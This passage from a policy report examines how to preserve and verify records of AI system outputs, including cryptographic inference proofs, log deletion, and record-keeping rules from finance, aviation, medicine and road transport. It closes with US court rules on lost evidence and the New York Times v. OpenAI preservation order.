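Those results are less impressive than they sound, because Ong and colleagues chose the cut-offs after looking at the errors in these same tests. They checked 1,200 answers on each hardware setup, 400 from each of three models, and even with no false alarms in that many answers, the true rate could be as high as about 0.25%. Ong and colleagues also expect TOPLOC to have trouble detecting small edits to a prompt or slight further training of the model, and it could barely distinguish 8-bit from 16-bit arithmetic.

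A provider can also cheat by letting a small model write the answer, running the finished text once through the large model, and saving the large model's fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues point out that such fingerprints show only that the text and the internal numbers are consistent, not that the large model generated the text. Their method of checking the recorded tokens against a shared random seed closes most of this gap.

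*INTELLECT-2* (2025) used TOPLOC to check a random sample of the text that strangers' computers generated for training the model. Checking can be up to 100 times faster than generating, and people who don't know which answers will be checked have a reason to be honest about all of them. But a random sample would probably miss the one answer that harmed the patient. A provider that wants evidence for later disputes should save the fingerprints of every answer, even if it checks only a few. Someone with the model's weights can then check the disputed answer. For a closed model, that means the provider or someone a court appoints.

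### Proofs that hide the model

**Zero-knowledge proofs** let a provider prove that a computation gave a certain result without revealing its private inputs, such as the weights. Kroll, Huey, Barocas and colleagues set out an early version of this idea for automated decisions in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017). An agency that selects taxpayers for audit could publish a commitment to its selection rule, which hides the rule but prevents the agency from swapping it later. The agency could then prove that it had applied the rule to a particular taxpayer without showing tax evaders how to avoid an audit.

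Until recently, proving that a response came from a particular large language model took too much computation to be practical. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 system that needed about 44 minutes per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes how a provider commits to a model once and then proves that its responses came from that model.

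*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the commitment for the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick takes 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests. One H100 chip then proves about 110 tokens per second. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, proving a 1,024-token request would cost about half a cent. Proving a request takes 72 to 94 times as much chip time as answering it. FlashProve's developers used the proof checker Lean to prove the method secure, but they don't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match.

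*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a competing system and points out gaps in what FlashProve checks. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but more loosely. That setting doesn't check random sampling or detect whether someone cut the reply short. If someone removed a warning not to exceed the dose from the end of the clinic assistant's answer, the proof would still verify.

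Sable covers the whole reply, including where it stops and the random choices made in generating it. Proving 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion parameters takes 92.5 seconds and costs 6.4 cents. Sable does this by replacing the model's rounded arithmetic with exact integers, which also makes every answer repeatable. But this changes the model's output. In one test, the integer version's top choice for the next token matched the original's at only 86.3% of positions, so the provider would have to serve the integer version to patients from the start. If it also kept the prompt, seed and weights, it could prove answers only when someone disputes them. The proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights.

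| Method | Measured cost | Errors | Who or what needs to be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed statement | No study here; a signature takes under a millisecond | Cannot detect a lie | The provider |
| Trusted hardware | No study here; the ordinary computation plus encryption | Fails if someone breaks into the chip | The chipmaker, and whoever has physical access |
| TOPLOC | 0.26 ms and 8 bytes per token, 81 ms to check | None in tests, but a small model can write the text | Someone who holds the weights |
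| FlashProve | 72 to 94 times the chip time, 18.78 MB per proof, 17 seconds to check | Negligible for what it proves, by default one token | The mathematics and the code |
| Sable | 41 to 50 times the computing time, 135 MiB per proof, 19 seconds to check | About 1 in 10^31 that a false proof passes | The mathematics and the code |

The two proof systems' slowdowns aren't directly comparable because each team measured against different serving software. A faster option is to check only part of the computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the provider puts all the model's intermediate values into a Merkle tree and reveals only those along one path through the network. Committing to the values took 5.8 milliseconds, whereas an older system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove a full computation. Checking one path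 could easily miss a change elsewhere in the network.

Even a perfect proof identifies a model only by its commitment. Unless whoever tested the model for safety recorded the same commitment, nobody can tell whether the tested model is the one that answered the patient. Agents also use tools, and Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) note that existing proofs cover the model's computation but not the tools, so a provider could invent a search result and then truthfully prove how the model responded to it.

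For most incidents, signed statements and stored fingerprints seem the best value at present. Full proofs make more sense for a few high-stakes uses, or for a single disputed answer.

### Deleting a conversation without breaking the log

Removing a record from a hash chain breaks the chain, so a company that needs to delete personal data usually keeps the conversation outside the chain and puts only its hash inside. When the retention period ends, the company deletes the text and leaves the hash. Alternatively, it can encrypt the stored conversation and later destroy the key. *aiAuthZ* erases the encrypted content of old entries but keeps their hashes, so the chain can still be verified. It also adds an entry recording the deletion.

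A hash can reveal the record it was made from if the record has few possible values. If a record contains only a nine-digit insurance number, there are a billion possibilities, and an ordinary computer can hash them all within minutes to find the match. The company should add a long random number to each record before hashing it, and delete that number when it deletes the text. The details left in the entry can also be sensitive, since they may show that a particular account wrote to a suicide helpline's chatbot at three in the morning.

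Destroying an encryption key deletes the conversation it protects only if no copy of the key survives in a backup, which is hard for outsiders to verify. Each conversation also needs its own key, or the company can't delete one without losing the rest. A legal hold has to cover the keys as well as the files, because the files can't be read without them. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) encrypts its entries by default and can disclose them one at a time, so an investigator can read the harmful exchange without seeing the rest.

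After the company deletes a conversation, the log can still show that the conversation took place at 10:14 and that the company erased it on schedule rather than the day after a complaint. Nobody can use the log to find out what the model told the patient. If the patient saved an exact copy and the random number was on her receipt, she can prove that her copy is genuine. She can't do this with a screenshot, because its hash would be different.

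### Draft standards for agent logs

Several groups tried to standardise these logs in 2026, mostly through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet. Anyone can submit a draft there, and a draft creates no legal duty. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common log format with hash chains and optional signatures. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines a format for an agent's messages and session details. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) covers agents that delegate tasks. Under Hood's (2026) proposal, the log's operator signs the entries so that an agent can't forge its own.

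A draft on agent identity from an official IETF working group goes further by requiring audit records to be tamper-evident. However, Zhao notes that the draft's minimum fields include the action an agent requested but not details such as an email's recipient. A log could meet that minimum without showing where a patient's file was sent. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, reached its final draft in August, and a European one was awaiting approval in late September.

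Zhao suggests that standards should also require each company to name a second party that records every important type of action, and to compare the two records routinely. That would probably help investigators more than another log format, because hash chains are already easy to add and a new format would not supply the missing emails.

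## Record-keeping in finance, aviation, medicine and road transport

The draft standards for agent logs are voluntary, but the law has required companies in several older industries to keep comparable records for decades. Regulators in those industries have already dealt with the objections AI companies raise about cost, privacy and secrecy. Most of the rules below are American.

### Finance: records that wait for no complaint

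US stockbrokers must keep their business records from the day they create them, whether or not anyone complains. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, sets the retention periods. The July 2026 text in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, requires brokers to keep their main trading and account records for six years and their business communications for three, with both easily accessible for the first two years.

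Some lesser-known clauses of the rule would suit AI systems well. A broker must keep each compliance manual, with every revision, until three years after it stops using the manual, and a company could treat system prompts the same way. For eighteen months, a broker must also be able to produce its reports on unusual activity in customers' accounts. If the broker didn't save a report and can no longer regenerate it because its computer system has changed, it must supply the parameters that produced the original. A firm that leaves the business must keep its records until the required periods end, but it isn't clear that anyone has this duty for the records of a bankrupt chatbot company.

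When brokers moved from paper to optical disks, the SEC (1997) required storage that nobody could rewrite or erase. Write-once storage is simple to trust, but a firm whose ordinary database changes all day has to maintain a separate copy for the regulator. The SEC (2022) therefore also allowed editable storage, provided the broker keeps a complete, time-stamped audit trail of every change and deletion, including who made it where applicable, and can recreate the original record from that trail. An investigator can use the audit trail to see what someone tried to change, which a write-once copy doesn't show. But the trail depends more on the firm's honesty, because the rule doesn't require outside timestamps or Merkle trees.

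The SEC requires a senior executive or an unaffiliated third party to sign an undertaking to supply the broker's records if the firm fails to. If another company stores the records on its servers, that company must also sign an undertaking and acknowledge that the records belong to the broker. When a model provider stores a clinic's conversations, the clinic usually has no comparable assurance beyond its contract.

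The SEC can punish a firm for missing records without showing that they would have proved anything. In December 2021, JPMorgan's brokerage arm agreed to pay the SEC $125 million. It admitted that it had kept none of the WhatsApp messages, texts and personal emails in which employees had often discussed business over nearly three years. In September 2022, sixteen firms agreed to pay a combined $1.1 billion for similar failures. The messages had never entered the firms' systems, so neither write-once storage nor an audit trail could have revealed the gap. An employee who asks a personal chatbot account for help with a client's portfolio creates the same problem.

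Rule 17a-4 covers communications about a broker's business however the broker writes them, so it probably already applies to an AI agent's messages to clients. If the advisory firm in Dehghantanha and Homayoun's invented case were a broker, it would have to keep those messages for three years. But the rule doesn't mention model versions or assembled contexts, so the firm could comply fully and still be unable to explain why the agent recommended a fraudulent product.

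### Aviation: a list of events that freezes the evidence

An airline's special duty to preserve evidence begins when something goes wrong. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* requires operators to notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, immediately after any accident that causes a death, a serious injury or substantial damage. They must also do so after certain incidents, even if nobody was hurt, such as a fire in flight, an airliner landing on the wrong runway, or the loss of more than half the cockpit displays. A pilot can recognise these events without knowing their cause.

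Section 830.10 makes the operator responsible for preserving the wreckage, the recorders and all records about the aircraft's operation and maintenance until the NTSB takes custody or releases them. The operator must also keep its internal memos about the event. People may move wreckage to free the injured or protect the public, but they should first sketch or photograph its position if they can. AI companies face a similar conflict between safety and preserving evidence when they roll back a dangerous model. A similar rule would let them roll it back as soon as they had saved the model, prompts and logs.

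The civil penalty for breaking these rules is at most $1,000 a day before adjustment for inflation, but anyone who knowingly hides part of a crashed aircraft can go to prison for up to ten years.

The NTSB investigates accidents to find the probable cause and prevent a repeat. Its procedures, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), describe investigations as fact-finding with "no adverse parties" and say they are not conducted to determine blame or liability. The NTSB has the first right to the evidence and decides alone how to test it. It can invite the airline and the manufacturer to contribute technical staff, who know the aircraft best, but not lawyers or anyone who represents insurers or claimants. A company that withholds information can lose its place in the investigation.

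Under the U.S. Code, nobody can use any part of an NTSB report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages over the accident. The rule is meant to encourage people to speak more freely, since the report can't be used to win damages from them. Injured passengers can still use the factual reports of individual investigators, but they have to prove cause and fault themselves.

### Flight 1282 and the two-hour recorder

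On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, came off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The cabin lost pressure and eight people suffered minor injuries, but the crew landed safely. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours of audio, recording over anything older.

According to the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), the door plug separated at 17:12, but the earliest sound left on the recorder was from 18:31. To preserve audio of the separation, someone had to cut the recorder's power by about 19:12, more than an hour and a half after landing. The airline's manual instructed pilots to pull the circuit breaker as soon as possible, but they didn't. By the time maintenance staff pulled it, the recorder had overwritten the whole flight.

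The flight data recorder kept the data from the accident flight, so the NTSB knew what the aircraft had done. It could not establish why the captain and a flight attendant had failed to reach each other over the interphone despite repeated attempts. The cause might have been the noise, the equipment or the procedure, and each would need a different fix. An AI company that logs an agent's commands but discards the assembled context would similarly leave investigators able to see what the agent did but not to establish why.

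Workers at Boeing's factory never made a more important record, the removal record that Boeing's own procedure required whenever they took parts off. They had opened the panel for a repair, and someone later closed it without the four bolts that should have held it in place. None of the staff said they knew who had opened the panel. Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the NTSB, told senators in March 2024 that the factory's security video had been overwritten too.

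The NTSB still worked out what had happened, largely because it had the physical parts. The bolt holes lacked the damage that bolts would have caused if torn out, and a Boeing photograph showed the panel closed with hardware missing. Investigators also removed the bolts from the matching panel on the other side of the aircraft and found that lifting it still took more than 150 pounds of force, which helps explain how the faulty panel had stayed in place for about 150 flights. An AI system leaves no physical evidence like this, so when a company doesn't make a record, investigators may have nothing else to examine.

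### From two hours to twenty-five

The Flight 1282 investigation is one of 22 since October 2018 that the NTSB lists as harmed by overwritten cockpit audio. Many involved near-collisions on runways, after which the aircraft kept flying. In an earlier incident, in San Francisco in 2017, an Air Canada jet lined up with a taxiway where other airliners were waiting and descended to about 100 feet before climbing away. The recorder had overwritten the audio of the approach before Air Canada's managers learned how serious the incident was.

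The NTSB asked for 25-hour cockpit voice recorders in 2018. European regulators required them on large aircraft built from 2021, and in 2024 the US Congress required them on airliners built after 16 May 2025. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) followed with *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026), which also applies to smaller new aircraft from a later date.

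Cost can hardly explain the wait for 25-hour recorders in new aircraft, since the FAA found that one cost at most $5,209 more than a two-hour recorder. Replacing the recorders in some 23,000 existing aircraft would cost about $580 million for the equipment alone, and the FAA left that requirement out of its rule. The NTSB criticises the omission in its *Recommendations Spotlight Archive*, although Congress has separately given airlines until May 2030 to replace the recorders in existing airliners. Requiring a good recorder in a new product is much cheaper than replacing the recorder in every product already in use.

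Pilots objected that a 25-hour recording would include earlier flights unrelated to the accident. They feared that employers, police or opposing lawyers would use the recordings, and that crews would stop speaking openly in the cockpit, where open talk prevents mistakes. The FAA replied that its rules already bar it from using a recording to fine pilots or take away their licences. However, the FAA doesn't control what an airline does with a recording once the airline gets it back.

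The law also limits access in court. Before releasing a recording, a judge must listen to it privately and decide that a party needs it for a fair trial. Anyone who receives it may use it only in that case. A similar limit on chatbot logs would answer part of the privacy argument for deleting them, but it would not protect the logs from hackers, and a later government could repeal it.

### Medicine: recording each change

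Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules require drug and device makers to keep records. If a company keeps these records electronically, 21 CFR Part 11 requires a secure, computer-generated audit trail with the date and time whenever someone creates, changes or deletes an entry. Changes must not hide earlier information, and the company must keep the trail for at least as long as the record itself.

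The FDA said in 2003 guidance that it would use discretion in enforcing Part 11's audit-trail requirement, though companies must still follow the rules that require the underlying records. Part 11 also doesn't cover ordinary hospital charts, so it doesn't help a patient whose AI-written note gets her dose wrong unless the visit was part of something the FDA regulates, such as a clinical trial.

The rules on changing a medical device are a better model for AI. Suppose a company sells software that looks for tumours in X-rays, and wants to retrain it on more images. It must assess whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If so, it normally needs the FDA's permission before selling the new version. If not, it can go ahead, but it must document the change and its reasoning. An investigator can later check what changed and why the company thought the change was safe.

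For frequently updated AI devices, Congress created an alternative in 2022. The company can submit a plan that describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what results they must achieve. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the company can release the updates it covers without applying again. The company still documents each update, and the FDA can inspect the records. Software sold by download must show its version number to the user, so a radiologist can note which version analysed a scan. Customers of an AI provider often can't tell which version they used, for the reasons given earlier.

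Since 2 February 2026, the FDA's quality rules for medical devices have followed an international standard, ISO 13485. A manufacturer must keep its records for at least the expected lifetime of the device, and for at least two years after releasing it. The manufacturer must usually report a death, a serious injury or a dangerous malfunction within 30 days of learning of it. The FDA can treat a device made without proper records as unlawful to sell, even if nothing is wrong with the device, and can ask a court to seize it or halt production. It can also seek civil penalties, with a basic limit of $15,000 per violation.

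A hospital chatbot that only drafts letters or answers general questions often falls outside the definition of a medical device. When it does, none of these requirements apply, and the company can change it without keeping a record.

### Road transport: a recorder in every car

Nearly all new American cars have an event data recorder, part of the airbag system that saves a few seconds of data around a crash. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, doesn't require carmakers to fit one. If they do, 49 CFR Part 563 specifies what it must record, including speed, braking and whether the driver was wearing a seat belt. A sudden change in speed triggers the recording, and if an airbag deploys, the recorder must lock the data against overwriting.

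The original rule required five seconds of data before the crash, with two readings a second. In December 2024 NHTSA raised this to 20 seconds at ten readings a second, with compliance originally due to begin in September 2027. Carmakers must also ensure that a tool for reading the data is commercially available, so that a police officer or an insurer's engineer doesn't depend on the manufacturer. Under a 2015 law, the data belongs to the car's owner or lessee, and others generally need consent or a court order to get it.

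The standard data can show that the car was travelling at 62 miles an hour, but not what a driver-assistance system detected ahead. To find that out, investigators need camera images and software logs, which carmakers store in their own formats and often on their own servers.

Since 2021, NHTSA has also ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. Under the version in force from June 2025, companies have five days to report the most serious crashes. A crash counts if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, so it still counts if the software switched itself off just before the collision. In June 2025, the maximum penalty for failing to report was $27,874 per violation per day.

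The duty begins when the company learns of the crash, which favours companies that collect little data. A carmaker whose vehicles send it data automatically will learn of many more crashes than one that waits for customers to call. AI companies would have the same incentive not to look for incidents if their duties depended only on what they knew.

A company can also report a crash but omit important facts. In October 2023, a car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA omitted the dragging. Cruise later agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million, and another $500,000 to settle a criminal charge over a false report. Investigators could discover the omission because the car had recorded video.

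### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He bent down to look for a phone he had dropped, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. It hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring Dillon Angulo.

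The most detailed record of the crash was a package of video and Autopilot data. The plaintiffs' experts concluded that within about three minutes of the crash, the car had sent this package to Tesla's servers and deleted its own copy. A police investigator asked Tesla for data but did not receive the package, and for years Tesla maintained that it didn't have it. According to an August 2025 Washington Post report, a hacker working for the plaintiffs then found traces of the upload in the car's computer, and Tesla located the data on its servers.

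The plaintiffs' lawyers told the jury that Tesla had hidden or lost key evidence. They used the recovered data to argue that Autopilot had been on and had neither braked nor given an adequate warning. Tesla said it had made an honest mistake and hadn't thought the data was there. It also argued that the driver alone was to blame, because he was searching for his phone while pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed.

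In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. The verdict concerned the car's design and Tesla's warnings, so it didn't settle whether Tesla had deliberately withheld anything.

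In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla has appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. Business groups filed briefs supporting Tesla on 9 July, and Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* describes a supporting brief from the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia. The briefs focus more on product liability law and the size of the punitive award than on the missing data.

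Whichever account of Tesla's conduct is right, the plaintiffs got the data only because the car's computer had survived and an expert could search it. If a chatbot company mistakenly told a family that it had no record of a conversation, the family would have no such computer to search. With a receipt for each upload, showing a hash and a time, the police would have known in 2019 what to ask for.

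### What carries over to AI

Automatic recording should transfer well to AI. Cockpit voice recorders and airbag systems record without any action by the pilot or driver. Flight 1282 shows the danger of automating recording but not preservation. Its voice recorder worked, but then overwrote the recording because a person had to stop it. An AI company's software should automatically suspend deletion when certain events occur, then notify staff.

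A fixed trigger can also work for AI, as long as it is based on events that a company can recognise before anyone has agreed on the cause. One could be a complaint linking the system to a death or a hospital stay. Another could be the company's decision to withdraw a model or prompt for safety reasons. Under that trigger, OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o and xAI's pause of Grok's replies would each have required the company to preserve the evidence that day. Companies might hesitate to withdraw a bad model if doing so brought in investigators, so the duty to preserve evidence should be cheap and private, and should apply equally to a company that leaves the model running after serious complaints.

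Independent custody is easier for AI in one respect, because an investigator can take an exact copy and leave the original in use. The finance rules may be a better guide than the aviation ones. Under the finance rules, the firm keeps the records, but somebody else must also be able to produce them, and the company running the servers can't refuse to hand them over.

### Where the comparison breaks down

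Commercial aviation has relatively few operators, all licensed, so a regulator can write to every one. Almost anyone can put a chatbot on a website, and it is unrealistic to expect every clinic and shop that does so to run an evidence programme. In cars, the manufacturer builds in the recorder, and the driver need not know it exists. Companies that make serving software and agents could similarly switch on good logging by default. But the Benavides case shows why the maker shouldn't hold the only copy.

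Because aircraft change slowly, the NTSB could study the intact panel on the other side of the same aeroplane, and inspectors could check other 737-9s for loose bolts. The NTSB's final report came out nearly eighteen months after the accident. A hosted model may well be withdrawn in that time, and some versions last only days. An AI investigator would need to secure the model snapshot in the first week, often before knowing whether the case was worth pursuing.

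The biggest difference from aviation is that a hole in the side of an aeroplane is obvious at once, while AI harms can stay hidden for months, like the financial agent that steered clients towards a bad product, or may show up only in statistics, like a lending model that turns down slightly too many women. A 25-hour recording loop is long enough for most aviation incidents. If people request AI logs after 180 days on average, the formula from earlier gives about a 0.6% chance that a 25-hour loop would still hold the relevant log. For harms of this kind, the finance approach of keeping records without waiting for a trigger is the only one of the four that would work reliably, but it also intrudes most on privacy.

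### An accident investigation body for AI

Several people have proposed an AI equivalent of the NTSB. In 2016 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman called for independent oversight of algorithms, including retrospective investigation of disasters, and he later called for a National Algorithms Safety Board. In 2017 the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box" that records their inputs and decisions for accident investigators. A safety board would need such recorders for evidence, and without a board, the company would be left to interpret its own data.

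Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors who investigate incidents involving self-driving vehicles to reduce future risks, without establishing blame. Starting with a single sector is sensible because a self-driving car crash is much easier to define than a harmful conversation with an AI system.

The United States tried something similar for computer security. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the government modelled partly on the NTSB, began work in 2022. In one case, it investigated Chinese hackers who had used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read US officials' email. Microsoft never established how they got the key, and said that because of its retention policies it had no logs with specific evidence of the theft. The board criticised Microsoft severely in 2024, so such a body can be candid about a powerful company. But the board could not compel evidence, some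 of its members worked for large technology companies, and the government dismissed all of them in January 2025 while they were investigating another major hack. An AI board would need legal independence and the power to demand records to avoid these weaknesses.

One objection to even a well-protected board is that it would have too many cases to investigate. If a chatbot has 500 million users and one in a million suffers serious harm each year, that is 500 cases annually from a single product, and establishing the cause of each might take hundreds of replays and access to the training data. The board would have to choose a few cases from which it could learn something new. Most injured people would get no investigation and would depend on the courts, as they do now.

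Companies would object to exposing their models. The NTSB handles trade secrets by letting companies mark material as confidential and giving them at least ten days' notice before publishing any of it. That protects a drawing of a door panel well enough, but model weights are more valuable and much easier to steal. An AI board should therefore probably run its tests on the company's own machines, with the board's staff choosing the tests and using hashes to confirm which model is running.

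A new AI board would also rely on the companies for expertise, as the NTSB does when it asks Boeing's engineers to help investigate a Boeing aircraft. This works partly because the NTSB has experienced specialists of its own and can physically examine the broken parts. An AI board would find it hard to hire such specialists, who could earn several times as much at the companies under investigation. Without them, it could end up issuing the provider's explanation as an official finding.

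Some victims' lawyers might prefer no board if it came with the American rule that keeps a board's reports out of court. A family could wait eighteen months for a clear account of what a chatbot did to their son and then be unable to show it to a jury. That seems too great a loss when the records are otherwise so hard to get. A better rule would let families use the evidence the board had collected, while protecting its opinion about the cause and the statements of employees who spoke openly.

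Finally, a board can only recommend changes. The NTSB asked for longer cockpit recordings in October 2018, and the FAA issued its rule more than seven years later, after an act of Congress. AI products would change many times over such a period. An AI board's final report would therefore be less valuable than the power to order a company, on the first day, to stop deleting evidence. The board could use that power in far more cases than it would investigate, and lift the order after a few months if nobody needed the evidence.

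### The four fields compared

| | Finance | Aviation | Medicine | Road transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What must be recorded | Trades, accounts, business communications and manuals | Cockpit sound, flight data and maintenance | Device design, testing, changes and complaints | Speed, braking and seat belts, if the car has a recorder; reports of automated-driving crashes |
| What triggers preservation | Creating the record | An accident or listed incident | Creating or changing the record; deaths, injuries and malfunctions also require a report | A sudden change in speed; for reports, the company learning of the crash |
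| How long | Three or six years for most records | Until the NTSB releases it, but voice recorders overwrite after 2 or 25 hours | The device's expected lifetime, and at least two years | No fixed period in the car; data locked after an airbag deploys |
| Form | Write-once storage, or editable storage with an audit trail | Protected recorders and the original wreckage | Electronic records with an audit trail that keeps earlier entries | Standard data that a commercial tool can read; other data in the carmaker's format |
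| Who holds it | The broker, with a second person or company bound to provide access | The operator, then the NTSB | The manufacturer, subject to FDA inspection | The car's owner, and the carmaker for uploaded data |
| Penalty | Fines, such as $125 million for JPMorgan's brokerage arm | Up to $1,000 a day before inflation; up to ten years in prison for hiding parts | Seizure, a halt to production, or civil penalties from a basic limit of $15,000 per violation | Up to $27,874 per violation per day for missing crash reports, at 2025 rates |

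## Court orders to preserve AI evidence and penalties for losing it

No accident board can yet order an AI company to stop deleting records, so in the United States this is mainly left to the civil courts. A company's duty to preserve evidence can begin before anyone sues it and without a court order. If the company ignores that duty, a judge can penalise it, but only after applying a series of tests whose drafters had mostly emails in mind.

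### When the duty begins

In US federal courts, the duty to preserve evidence begins once a party should expect a lawsuit. A lawyer's letter, a serious complaint or the event itself can start it. If a company's safety staff have read a user's chats about attacking a school and then see the attack on the news, they should know even without a letter that the chats will matter.

The duty can begin on different days for different companies. Suppose the clinic's patient takes a double dose on 1 March and complains from hospital on 20 March. The clinic should expect a claim from then on, so if it lets its log of the conversation expire on 31 March, it has probably broken its duty. The model provider breaks no rule by deleting its own copy on the same day, because it first hears of the patient on 15 April, from a lawyer.

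The patient also has a duty to preserve evidence, and it may begin before the clinic's because she knows she is thinking of suing. If she clears her chat history after consulting a lawyer, the clinic can ask the judge to penalise her.

### The tests in Rule 37(e)

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure has governed lost electronic records in its present form since December 2015. The judge applies its tests roughly in this order:

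| Test | What the judge asks | What the clinic might argue |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Did the clinic have to keep the log at the time it was lost? | Nobody had complained yet |
| Reasonable steps | Did the clinic lose the log because it failed to take reasonable steps? | Staff switched deletion off, but a software update switched it back on |
| Replaceability | Can anyone restore the log or get the same information elsewhere? | The provider has a copy |
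| Prejudice | Does the loss harm the patient's case? | Her medical chart already contains the wrong dose |
| Intent | Did the clinic mean to deprive her of the evidence? | Nobody remembered the deletion schedule |

If the clinic wins on any of the first three tests, the rule provides no penalty. If it loses on all three and the missing log has hurt the patient's case, the judge can order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice". The judge might let the patient's lawyer tell the jury about the missing log, or stop the clinic from relying on similar logs that help its case.

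The severe penalties require intent. If the patient proves it, the judge can presume that the log was unfavourable to the clinic, instruct the jury to presume it, or decide the whole case for the patient. A federal court in Texas held in *BHI Energy v. KVP Holdings* (2024) that a party who proves intent doesn't have to prove prejudice separately. The federal appeals court in New York decided in *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025) that a party need only show that intent was more likely than not. Some courts used to allow a presumption against a party that had lost evidence through carelessness. The rule's drafters ended this partly because companies were keeping far too much information for fear of it.

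The hardest test to apply to AI is whether lost evidence can be replaced. A screenshot may replace the answer's text, but not the assembled context or the model version. The clinic might offer to rerun the same request and hand over the result, but a judge should be wary of accepting that in place of the log.

These tests apply only in federal court. Adam Raine's parents sued in a California state court, where a state law gives similar protection to companies that lose data through routine, good-faith deletion.

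### Why routine deletion usually goes unpunished

A company has no duty to keep a log that expires on schedule before anyone could foresee a dispute. The judge therefore doesn't consider intent, so the company's reason for choosing a short schedule matters little. In a 2005 case about Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, the US Supreme Court observed that businesses commonly adopt retention policies partly to keep information from others, including the government.

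Before requiring a company to preserve evidence, courts generally look for a more specific threat of litigation than the certainty that somebody will eventually sue a chatbot company with hundreds of millions of users. Otherwise, every large company would be under a permanent legal hold, and keeping everyone's conversations would harm users' privacy. But this means a company that deletes logs after 30 days is safer in court than one that keeps them for two years and then mishandles a hold.

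Breaking another record-keeping law doesn't automatically lead to a penalty under Rule 37(e). According to the drafters' notes, a separate legal duty to keep a record isn't necessarily a duty to keep it for a particular lawsuit. A California police department could therefore break SB 524 by losing an AI-written first draft and still avoid a penalty under the rule.

Evidence that many cases share is better protected. After several families have sued over the same model, its maker can hardly claim that it couldn't foresee another suit. A legal hold for the first family's case should also keep the weights and system prompts available for later cases. It won't preserve the later families' conversations, because the maker usually has to be warned about each of those separately.

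### The New York Times and OpenAI's deleted chats

The biggest dispute over AI logs so far is a copyright case. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023, and other publishers followed. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs so they could measure how often it reproduced their articles. The Times asked OpenAI in January 2024 to preserve its models' output, but OpenAI kept deleting temporary chats and chats that users had erased.

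A year later the publishers asked the court to make OpenAI keep all user output data. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Pushes Back on NYT Request to Preserve User Output Data* (2025) reported that OpenAI called the request "extraordinary" and disproportionate. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang declined to order OpenAI to keep everything at that stage, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats users wanted deleted.

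By 13 May OpenAI had given her no commitment to do so. Judge Wang's *Order* (2025) of that date required the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it. OpenAI objected that it had never singled out data for deletion because of the lawsuit, and that the Times's lawyers already knew its retention policies. Judge Wang declined to reconsider, and on 26 June the district judge, Sidney Stein, denied OpenAI's objection.

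The two sides then negotiated an end to the continuing duty. According to Duane Morris, it ended on 26 September 2025, and the court approved the agreement on 9 October. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to continue preserving data from an agreed list of accounts.

The order was in force for 136 days, but it came 503 days after the Times sued. OpenAI usually takes up to 30 days to erase a deleted chat, so the order may also have preserved some chats that users had deleted in late April. It could not recover anything already erased when it was issued.

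An order made for newspapers may have accidentally preserved evidence for other people. If an American user deleted a dangerous answer in June 2025 and later sued over it, the conversation could still be in the set-aside store. The user would need their own court order to get it, and would have to ask for one before OpenAI is free to delete the store. If the user had deleted the answer in February, the conversation would probably be gone.

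### Twenty million chats, then 88 million more

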